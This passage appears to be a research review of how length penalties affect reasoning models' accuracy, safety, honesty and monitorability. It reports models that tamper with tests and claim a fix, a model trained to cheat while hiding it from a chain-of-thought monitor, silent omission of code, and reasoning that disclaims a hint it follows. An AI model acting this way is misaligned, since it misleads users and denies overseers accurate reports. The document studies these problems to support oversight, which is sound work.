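Suppose 50 tokens of reasoning raise the chance of a good output by 30 percentage points on 10% of inputs and make no difference on the rest, for an average gain of 3 points. If the penalty for 50 tokens equals 4 points, a model that cannot identify the inputs that benefit gets more reward by never reasoning, even though the gain on those inputs is more than seven times the penalty. If it could identify those inputs, it could keep the useful reasoning, but early in training the easiest way to raise its reward may still be to shorten its reasoning on every input. It would then produce few long attempts from which to learn where reasoning helps.

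The average score can hide this loss for some time. In the example, dropping all reasoning lowers average quality by only 3 points, which a developer might accept, but it lowers quality on the hard inputs by 30 points.

### When longer reasoning hurts

Shortening a model's reasoning can also improve its answers. Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues without improving the answer, and sometimes makes it worse. In the clearest test, Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and otherwise identical settings. Across four mathematics tests and two programming tests, accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. The best version of one 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over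 12,000 tokens.

The pattern was weaker in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one. The training set-up may also explain part of the gap in the 4-billion-parameter model. Training capped rollouts at 16,000 tokens, and a model that averages over 12,000 probably reached that limit often, so it may have learned less from its longest attempts.

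To find out why accuracy fell, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and looked at the most common one. As models wrote more, the most common answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of a single answer had stopped rising. More of the answers also differed from the most common one.

An invented example with two questions and ten attempts at each shows how both can happen.

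| | Correct on question A | Correct on question B | Accuracy of a single answer | Questions whose most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 (5 agree on a wrong answer) | 60% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 (the rest all differ) | 55% | 2 of 2 |

With the longer reasoning, the model gives the right answer to question B more often than any other answer, but it also gets question A wrong more often. The shorter reasoning is therefore better for a user who asks once, while the longer is better for a user who can pay for ten attempts and take the most common answer. A company that shortens reasoning to the best length for a single answer can save money and improve accuracy for most users, but it gives up some ability that only repeated sampling would reveal.

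Overthinking is harder to show by comparing a model's own long and short answers. Liu and colleagues found that the original 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on AIME averaged 736 reasoning steps, while its correct answers averaged 245. But a model that is stuck will keep reasoning, so the length may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty but not for this effect. Experiments that force a finished model to continue reasoning give better evidence, and Nohara and colleagues cite one in which the extra reasoning made answers less accurate.

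In the same analysis, DLER shortened wrong answers from 736 steps to 131 and correct ones from 245 to 108. Most of the reduction therefore came from attempts that would have failed anyway, and a user loses little when a model ends those sooner. Words that signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "However" and "Hmm", also fell from 85 to 28 per correct answer, so the model evidently didn't need most of them on these contest problems.

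### How far the results apply to deployed models

These experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the starting models were unusually wordy. The models used by Arora and Zanette and by Liu and colleagues had learned to reason by imitating R1, and no one had yet trained them to be brief. A leading model of late 2026 has probably already lost much of that excess. Moonshot's tests of Toggle on a far larger model shortened output by 25 to 30%, which is probably a better guide to what a company can still gain than DLER's 70%. The accuracy losses may also differ in a leading model, and the results on model size are mixed. The smaller of the DeepSeek models usually lost more accuracy under a strong length penalty. Of Rakotonirina and colleagues' two models, the larger lost more accuracy, but its output was also shortened more.

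Nearly all of the training used mathematics or programming problems, for which a program can check the answer. This check keeps a length penalty from rewarding careless work, because a wrong answer scores zero however short it is. For a legal summary or a research report, the developer needs another model to judge quality, and that model may fail to detect a missing source or an untested claim. The shorter report then receives a higher reward even though it is worse. If the judging model gives full marks to a summary that leaves out an important exception, Arora and Zanette's formula will treat the summary as a short, correct answer.

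## Training experiments on honesty, safety and shortcuts

A length penalty can change how a model behaves on other tasks even if its mathematics scores stay the same. Those scores don't measure whether the model still refuses to help with a fraud, admits that it lacks the information to answer, or states what led it to an answer. Researchers have begun to test these behaviors in open models trained to reason briefly. Some behaviors got worse and others improved, and the method of shortening often mattered more than the number of tokens saved.

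### Refusing harmful requests

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared shortened models with the originals on four tests. HarmBench consists of 400 harmful requests, and another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each response as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out harmful tasks that involve several steps and tools. FaithEval contains questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text, and a model passes if its response states this. MMLU-ProX covers general knowledge in 29 languages.

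Zeng and colleagues had the most methods to choose from for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. L1 uses reinforcement learning to make a model keep to a requested length. Its Exact version trains the model to match that length, and its Max version trains it to stay within the length. TokenSkip drops tokens from the reasoning, and "Be concise" adds those two words to the system prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs in which the better reply was also shorter.

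| Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Reasoning tokens on those requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 682 | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| L1 Exact | 58.8% | 553 | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| L1 Max | 58.0% | 505 | 61.3% | 76.2% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 880 | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 500 | 54.3% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 65.0% | 648 | 55.4% | 75.0% |

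The L1 models responded unsafely to about 40 more of the 400 requests than the original model did. Shorter reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because TokenSkip and L1 Max used almost the same number of tokens, and TokenSkip's share of safe responses was 7 percentage points higher. The instruction to be concise lengthened the reasoning on harmful requests, but the share of safe responses fell by about 6 points.

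Other models also show no simple link between shorter reasoning and safety. O1-Pruner, a training method that favors shorter reasoning, halved the length of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model's reasoning on these requests and lowered its share of safe responses from 64.2% to 54.2%. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one way of averaging its weights with another model's cut reasoning length by 84% and raised the safe share from 71.5% to 75.2%. A different way of combining the weights cut reasoning length by 68% and lowered the safe share to 62.0%. DPO cut the same model's token use by 73% and raised the safe share to 82.2%.

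Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible mechanisms. Further training may overwrite some of the weights that make a model refuse, which earlier researchers had observed even when the new training data were harmless. Or the model may use its reasoning to consider whether a request is harmful, so shortening the reasoning removes the chance to reconsider. TokenSkip's result counts somewhat against the second mechanism, at least for Qwen3-8B. It removed more than a quarter of the reasoning, but the share of safe responses fell by only 3.5 points, or 14 requests, which is small enough to be noise.

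The experiment cannot separate the two mechanisms because it compares each model trained to be brief with the original, not with one given the same extra training without pressure to be brief. If any further training weakens refusals, the drop in L1's refusals may have little to do with length. The automatic judge also adds some error, though it agreed with human reviewers on 90% of a sample of 513 responses and erred in both directions.

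A combined score for safety and length can hide losses of this size. The one that Zeng and colleagues calculate is

(new safe share / original safe share)² × √(original tokens / new tokens)

and anything above 1 counts as a net benefit. For QwQ after O1-Pruner, this gives 0.71 × 1.42, or about 1.02. By that standard, halving the reasoning made up for 40 more unsafe responses. They recommend that developers publish the plain changes in each test alongside such scores, and treat safety as a separate requirement from token savings.

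The LessWrong experiments mentioned earlier include the comparison this study lacks. Over about two weeks, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 math problems with Arora and Zanette's reward for short correct answers, once with a length penalty of a = 0.4 and once with no length penalty (a = 0). They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model and also tested the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained. Their strongest penalties cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME contest held up in the runs they checked.

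The researchers then gave the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception and sorted the responses into four groups: full compliance, compliance with caveats, explained refusal, and terse refusal. In all three model families, the penalty made terse refusals more common and explained refusals less common. These differences were 2.4 to 7 times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, especially the largest. Total compliance changed little, and not in the same direction for every model. The penalty therefore mainly changed how the models refused, and a terse refusal is the shortest acceptable response to such a request.

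These results don't contradict the L1 results, because the two sets come from different models, rewards and requests. They show that a developer can shorten a model's reasoning a great deal without making the model much more willing to help with fraud.

### Guessing when there is no answer

Most rewards for mathematics don't favor "I don't know" over a wrong answer. If both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". A length penalty can favor guessing even more, because it reduces the net reward for working out the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and the penalty is one point per 100,000 tokens. A model can guess immediately with a 20% chance of success, or write 20,000 tokens and raise the chance to 35%. The reasoning adds 0.15 points to the expected reward but incurs a penalty of 0.20, so the model scores higher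 on average by guessing.

FaithEval tests something similar, since the model has to notice that the text doesn't contain the answer instead of inventing one. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that models recognized at different reasoning lengths.

| Starting model | Method | Reasoning tokens | Recognized as unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | L1 Exact | 1,125 → 395 | 51.0% → 34.6% |
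| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion | L1 Max | 1,125 → 409 | 51.0% → 36.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | Thinkless | 487 → 691 | 53.2% → 36.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | L1 Exact | 373 → 362 | 60.2% → 56.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | DPO | 373 → 231 | 60.2% → 63.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | L1 Exact | 523 → 373 | 75.8% → 79.0% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | O1-Pruner | 497 → 383 | 67.4% → 73.0% |

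The smallest models had the largest declines in their ability to reject unanswerable questions. L1 made DeepScaleR accept about 16 more of these questions in every hundred, while the same method slightly improved Qwen3-8B. Changes in reasoning length again don't explain the pattern. Thinkless, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason at length, caused a similar decline in another small model, even though that model's reasoning on this test grew by 42%. DPO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by more than a third, yet the model did slightly better.

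These figures only partly measure guessing. Every question in this part of FaithEval is unanswerable, so a model that always replied "the text doesn't say" would get full marks. Some of the larger models' improvement could come from a general tendency to decline to answer, which would make them less useful on questions that do have answers.

The test also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. To find out whether brevity harms calibration, a researcher would have to run one model at several effort levels on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and record its confidence each time. If lower effort reduced accuracy but not confidence, users would get more wrong answers with no warning. If confidence fell too, they would at least know which answers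 to check.

The LessWrong experiments found no sign of a large increase in invented facts in ordinary conversation. A language model compared how two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained with the penalty and one without, replied to 100 real user messages. It looked for confident falsehoods, confused or contradictory passages, a hostile tone, and too much or too little information, and found the two versions very similar. But a sample of 100 can only reveal large differences. If one version made things up in 10% of its replies, the other would have to do so in nearly 20% before the gap clearly exceeded chance. The judge was also a language model whose instructions mentioned no reference answers, so it could have missed the same falsehoods in both versions.

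### Shortcuts in spelling and code

The two researchers found clearer harm when they examined how the shortened models did particular tasks. In the first task, they gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts. It recited the text word by word and checked each one, which is slow but reliable. After training with a = 0.4, the model was right 84% of the time.

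In half of its wrong attempts, the shortened model considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded that there were no errors. It chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan for the whole task as well as trimming words along the way. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking individual words, so training had made this careful method less likely but had not removed it.

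The 10-point drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The drop was measured against the original model, not the a = 0 version, so how much of it came from mathematics training in general is unclear. However, the model's choice of a shortcut that skips words is what one would expect from a reward that favors short answers.

The second task came from a benchmark of code refactoring, which means reorganizing a program without changing what it does. The model received the code of a class, which groups related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a separate function, update every call to it, and return the complete code. The researchers ran each task 50 times on three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one trained without a penalty, and their most compressed model, trained for 100 steps at a = 0.4 and 60 more at a = 0.6.

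The compressed model did much worse on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been and left out the methods after it. Those methods needed no changes, so the model had made every edit that required thought and omitted text it only had to copy.

To test whether the compressed model would also skip methods that needed editing, the researchers reordered the code so that a later method called the one the model had to move. The compressed model then included the later methods, and its accuracy recovered completely. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy about copying but still completed the task "in essence".

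That conclusion is too generous from a user's point of view. The user asked for the complete code, and pasting the reply over the old file would delete working methods. A person reading the reply might notice the missing methods, but an agent that writes files automatically might not. The error would then appear only when another part of the program called one of them.

Qwen3-4B also gave no warning that it was leaving methods out. The researchers had a judging model read its chains of thought for signs of this decision, and the judge could not detect it. Reading the reasoning would not have protected the user here, but running the program's tests or comparing the old and new files might have.

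The training reward applied only to mathematics problems, so it never favored incomplete code. It taught the model that text which doesn't affect the final answer lowers the score. That lesson is nearly always harmless in mathematics, where only the final answer is graded, but in refactoring, the text the model is meant to reproduce is part of the answer. A developer could reduce the problem by including training tasks that score zero when anything is missing.

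The researchers selected these two cases for close study, so the cases provide little evidence of how often such shortcuts occur. But they show two behaviors to look for in larger models: choosing at the outset a method that needs less computation, and leaving material out of long outputs without being asked.

### Two measures of faithfulness

A shorter chain of thought might also leave out the real reason for an answer. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it. The chain of thought is faithful if it makes that influence clear.

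Arora and Zanette ran a test of this kind on their own models and reported that length penalties made the reasoning less faithful. The LessWrong researchers used about 5,000 questions and several types of hint, and found that faithfulness instead rose steadily as the penalty shortened the models' reasoning. This held for Qwen3-4B, the Nemotron model and the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette had trained.

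The two pairs disagree because they counted different things as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention of the hint counted. The LessWrong researchers had a language model decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If a model notes the professor's opinion, says it must think independently and then settles on the professor's answer, its reasoning counts as faithful under the word search but not under the language model's assessment.

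An invented example shows how the two rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose each model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions.

| | Mentions the hint and relies on it | Mentions it but claims independence | Never mentions it | Faithful by mention | Faithful by reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 20 | 45 | 35 | 65% | 20% |
| After the penalty | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50% | 35% |

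The shortened model mentions the hint less often, as expected of a model that writes less overall. But when it does, it more often presents the hint as a reason for its answer.

The LessWrong researchers also repeated Arora and Zanette's test and matched their results within the margin of error for all but one model, so neither pair appears to have made a measurement mistake. They had to try the hint in several positions to match the earlier figures, because moving it from the beginning of the prompt to the middle or end changed the rates considerably. Because the measure depends so much on where the hint is placed, it is a weak basis for claims about a model's honesty in general.

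Counting how often the chain of thought admits relying on the hint is a better test of whether the model tells the truth about its reasons than searching for keywords. A chain of thought that disclaims a hint while following it is misleading, but the keyword search scores it as highly as one that admits using the hint. A bare mention still helps someone monitoring the model, who can suspect a connection if the professor's opinion appears in both the reasoning and the answer. They would have no such clue if the reasoning never mentioned the opinion.

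The researchers then tested whether faithfulness increased only because shorter chains were already more faithful. They sorted the original model's chains by length, measured how faithful each group was, and calculated how much faithfulness would rise if training changed only the mix of lengths. For example, if short chains were faithful 40% of the time and long ones 20%, raising the share of short chains from 50% to 80% would raise faithfulness from 30% to 36%. If faithfulness instead rose to 45%, the change in length would account for 6 of the 15 points. For Qwen3-4B trained with the strongest penalty, about 59% of the actual increase remained after this adjustment.

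The researchers have no convincing explanation for the rest. One candidate was backtracking, in which a model writes "wait" and reconsiders. Among reasoning chains of the same length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful, but the penalty made backtracking rarer overall, so the evidence is mixed. Faithfulness also peaked at a certain length in every version of the model, so a penalty that pushed reasoning well below that length could reverse the gain.

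A follow-up test supported the main finding. After each switched answer, the researchers asked the model whether the hint had significantly influenced its answer. They asked twice, with "yes" confirming the influence in one wording and "no" confirming it in the other, to cancel out a general tendency to agree. Where the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the shortened model reported the hint's influence more often than the original model did. This was still true when both models were given the same reasoning, written by the original model.

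Both studies measure faithfulness only on questions where the hint changed the answer. If training changes which questions those are, part of the difference in faithfulness may come from the questions rather than the reasoning. The models are also small, and a hint in a quiz question is an easy test of honesty, because a model has no reason to hide that it followed a professor's opinion, while it might have reason to hide that it tampered with a test.

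### Reasoning with missing steps

A chain of thought can state the main reason for an answer but omit many of the steps. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in a much larger model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it on hard science questions with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, √(coverage × legibility), so a chain with a coverage of 3 and a legibility of 4 scores about 3.46.

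| Test | Before compression | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The score fell on all three tests and fell further with more training, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The losses were modest, the largest about 8% of the original score. They also partly reflect how the score is defined, because a chain that leaves out steps loses coverage even if those steps would have revealed nothing a monitor needed.

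Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with a second round of training. Its reward measures how much a chain of thought helps predict the answer that follows it. The training software samples several chains for the same question and calculates how probable the model's answer is after each. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 after three others, the average is 0.5, and the reward for a one-token answer is the natural logarithm of 0.9 / 0.5, about 0.59. If the answer were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help a monitor predict the answer.

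On its own, this reward could teach the model a private code in which an odd phrase signals a certain answer. To prevent this, a second term penalizes the model if it starts to give different answers after the same reasoning. The method also caps the reward for reasoning chains that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.

On GPQA Diamond, the extra training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. If compression had cut a typical chain from 1,000 tokens to 500, the repaired model would write about 600, and its score would be about 3.66. The training recovered less of the lost monitorability on the other two tests, 42% on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, and kept 82% and 73% of the token savings. Accuracy on these two tests stayed the same or improved.

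A related experiment in the same study suggests that adding words alone would not have the same effect. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair training and 37.4% after it, with only slightly more false alarms. A model they rewarded simply for writing more wrote nearly as much on average as the repaired model, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating.

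A developer that wants short reasoning can therefore recover some of the monitorability that compression removes, but doing so requires more training and gives up about a fifth of the savings in the best case. It is uncertain whether developers would accept this, since customers see the token count on their bill but seldom see a monitorability score.

Anwar and colleagues' result is compatible with the increase in faithfulness on the hint test. A compressed reasoning chain might read "the professor says B, so B". It would do well on the hint test because it gives the decisive reason, but badly on coverage because it leaves out the working.

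### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI uses a more practical definition of monitorability: how accurately a monitor can predict something about a model's behavior, such as whether it cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score this as

share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.76. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags all work as cheating scores zero.

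The paper introduces 13 evaluations of three types. The first type changes the model's situation and checks whether the monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed, as in the hint test. The second uses problems with only a few valid solutions and checks whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. The third includes programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so any model that passes the tests must have tampered with something.

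Guan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at several effort levels and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The models were generally hard to monitor when the chains were short, or when the monitor had only their actions and final answers. Two examples from the impossible tasks show how much the text of the reasoning can matter. In one, the model considered a trick and noted that it was "arguably cheating". In the other, it tampered with the tests without mentioning this in its reasoning, then told the user that it had fixed the problem.

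This evidence concerns the effort setting, not a length penalty. The result would carry over to training only if a model that learns to be brief leaves out the same things as one that runs at low effort. Guan and colleagues expect length penalties to have some effect and list them among the reasons monitorability may decline. But they found no material decline during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, where monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level.

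OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared a series of models of increasing size at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often match a larger one at low effort, and was easier to monitor. The paper calls the extra inference this requires a "monitorability tax". A company trying to reduce its serving cost wants to avoid that extra inference, though the amount is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

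A cheaper option is to ask for an explanation only when there is cause for concern. OpenAI had models answer follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", while their earlier reasoning was still in view. This made the models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, which revealed more than the reply to the user. A company could run a model cheaply by default and pay for the extra tokens only in suspicious cases, but it would first have to identify those cases from a short chain of thought or from the model's actions.

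### Models that need less written reasoning

By late 2026, several groups were reporting that leading models had become harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who test models for the UK AI Security Institute before release, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Constantin reports that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (*Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026).

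Length penalties may explain why Astra writes less, since OpenAI says it trained the model to use fewer tokens, but a model can also write less because it needs to write less. Before producing each token, a model does a lot of internal computation that never appears as text. If it can solve a problem within that computation, it can answer correctly with little or no chain of thought.

OpenAI's own research favors this second explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning shows. They found that models perform better without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in their initial training. This is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token.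 Some changes to a model's architecture also improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues describe both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and calls on all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their models. A correlation across models is weaker evidence than an experiment, because models with lower perplexity are usually newer and differ in other ways too.

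A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more hidden computation without writing more text. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two small looped models, Ouro, on eight tasks. On most tasks, the number of tokens stayed fairly stable as the number of loops changed. Between four and eight loops, changes in monitorability correlated only weakly with changes in length (0.25 and 0.17), and neither correlation was statistically significant. A model can therefore become harder or easier to monitor while its chain of thought stays about the same length.

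The two explanations can also work together. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 95% of the time with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 60% of the time with none, and the penalty is again one point per 100,000 tokens. The model averages 0.90 points with reasoning and 0.60 without, so it keeps its chain of thought. Now suppose better initial training raises the success rate without reasoning to 93%. The model now scores higher by answering directly, so further reinforcement learning will tend to remove the written reasoning on these problems. Without the penalty, it would still score slightly higher with reasoning.

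In that case, the chain of thought would shrink when the developer introduced a better base model, even though the penalty had not changed. The new model and the penalty would both be necessary for this to happen, but an outside observer would probably attribute it to the model, and a critic of cost-cutting would probably blame the penalty. Only a developer can separate the two effects in a leading model, by training the same base model with and without the penalty and comparing how well a monitor does on each.

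## Tests of agents that take fewer steps

Besides writing less, an agent can do less work, such as by opening fewer files, making fewer searches or finishing without testing its code. The software resends the conversation at every step, so skipping a step saves more than the text of that step. Researchers have trained agents to make fewer tool calls and measured how often they still succeed. Many of these agents did about as well as before with half the calls or fewer, but some almost stopped using tools. Few of the experiments measured whether the agents still checked their work.

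### Rewards that limit steps

The simplest way to discourage steps is to subtract a fixed charge for each tool call:

reward = correctness − c × calls

Like a length penalty, this deduction can favor guessing. If c is 0.05 points, an immediate guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.30 points on average, while four searches that raise the chance to 45% earn 0.45 − 0.20, or 0.25. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* when they added a reward for tool efficiency to the reward for correctness. Their model earned more by making fewer calls even when its answers were wrong.

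Their solution, called OTC-PO, multiplies the two rewards instead. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however few calls the agent made. In the example, if four searches multiply the reward by 0.8, searching gets 0.36 points on average, more than guessing does.

In one version of OTC-PO, the multiplier depends on n, the fewest calls that any correct attempt at the same question has needed so far. For a correct attempt with m calls, where n is above zero, the multiplier is

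sin(π × m / (m + n))

If n is 2, an attempt with two calls keeps its full reward, one with four calls keeps 87% and one with eight keeps 59%. During training, n can fall but never rise, so one lucky guess sets n to zero for that question, and every later attempt that searches loses part of its reward.

A developer can also cap the number of steps. The effect depends on how training treats a run that reaches the cap. In Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, such a run scores zero, the same as a failure. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and Chen instead exclude from training any run that exceeds a length limit, so the limit does not directly train the agent to finish sooner.

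Moonshot counts only the longest sequential chain of steps when it trains Kimi K2.5 to divide work among agents. A main agent hands parts of a task to subagents, which work at the same time. For each stage, Moonshot adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. The *Kimi K2.5* paper calls the sum over all stages "critical steps".

Suppose a single agent would need 40 steps for a task. With subagents, the main agent spends one step launching four of them, which run in parallel for 8, 10, 12 and 15 steps, and one more step combining their results. The run has 17 critical steps (1 + 15 + 1) but 47 steps in total. If all steps take equally long, the user waits less than half as long. But at 2,000 tokens per step, the agents write 94,000 tokens instead of 80,000.

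Subagents can still lower the bill because each one re-reads only its own short history. Under the assumptions of the earlier 50-step example, this reduces re-reading from 3.1 million cached tokens to about 1 million. The saving shrinks if every subagent must first read the same background material.

Moonshot also gave the main agent temporary rewards for launching subagents and for subtasks the subagents completed. The second reward discouraged it from launching many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. On broad searches, parallel agents finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0%. F1 is higher when agents find more of the right items and include fewer wrong ones. Moonshot's rewards are better evidence that it wanted speed than that it wanted to save tokens.

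### Search agents with fewer calls

Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with training for correctness alone, using the same starting models and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives results on NQ, a set of factual questions that the models answered using a search engine.

| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Correctness only | OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 3.28 calls, 44.9% correct | 1.04 calls, 44.6% correct |
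| 7 billion, GRPO | 1.70 calls, 39.9% | 0.99 calls, 44.4% |
| 3 billion, PPO | 1.74 calls, 40.3% | 1.01 calls, 35.5% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 1.43 calls, 40.4% | 1.01 calls, 44.4% |

The largest reduction, 68%, came with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only in the smaller model trained with PPO. The same model gained 4 points with GRPO, so size alone does not explain the loss. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could run code to help it solve AIME problems. After OTC-PO training, it ran code about a third as often as before, while solving as many problems from the 2024 contest and one fewer from 2025.

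Most of these questions need only a search or two, so an agent has few checks to skip. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained agents on longer tasks and tested them on GAIA, whose questions can require web searches, local files and code. They first used a model to judge 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models, and it marked 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

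Their reward gives each task a fixed budget of calls, which a judging model estimates before training from a run that is known to have succeeded. It counts repeated calls twice and adds a charge for missing evidence:

cost = calls / budget + share of the required evidence not found

reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − cost))

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and γ sets how strongly the number of calls affects the score. With a budget of five calls and γ = 1, a correct answer after three calls earns 1.19 points if the agent found all the evidence, but only 0.95 if it found half. A correct answer after ten calls with all the evidence earns 0.62. The agent therefore gains by making fewer calls only if it still collects most of the evidence.

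The penalty is larger when the prompt sets effort to "low" than when it sets effort to "high", so a single model learns to work at both effort levels.

| GAIA questions | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 8.3 calls, 27.5% correct | 4.1 calls, 28.1% | 5.0 calls, 31.9% | 7.6 calls, 31.9% |
| 9 billion | 8.3 calls, 40.2% | 5.0 calls, 40.6% | 3.4 calls, 39.8% | 4.4 calls, 43.8% |
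| 27 billion | 10.7 calls, 51.3% | 5.6 calls, 52.1% | 5.2 calls, 57.4% | 6.1 calls, 54.7% |

All of the trained models made fewer calls, and none lost significant accuracy on GAIA. Ye and colleagues did not train a version for correctness alone, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the penalty for calls.

In the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, more than half of the reduction in calls came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit. Almost all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer, so users lost little when the model stopped repeating itself. Calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run before and after training, so the reduction did not come only from giving up on hard questions.

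But the judging model classed 21% of the removed calls as necessary, which is about one per question. The 9-billion-parameter model also became less accurate on four sets of simpler questions, most of which need two pieces of information. On one set, 2Wiki, its accuracy at low effort fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. These questions had fewer wasteful searches to remove, so the training removed useful ones. The other two model sizes had no significant losses in accuracy on these sets.

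OTC-PO failed more severely when Ye and colleagues applied it to the 27-billion-parameter model. After 300 training steps, the model made only 0.01 calls per attempt, and they had to use an earlier version for their comparison. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can produce agents that avoid tools altogether. Once an agent avoids tools in nearly every attempt, it has few chances to learn that a search would have helped. Similarly, models that Moonshot trained under tight token limits stopped trying long solutions.

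Rewarding a model for making fewer tool calls can also improve accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against charts and other evidence, with and without OTC's efficiency term, keeping everything else the same. The term reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, halved response length and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on two tests. This may be because unnecessary calls bring in misleading material. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes this risk and reports a method that cut calls by 18% and raised accuracy by an average of 1.85 points.

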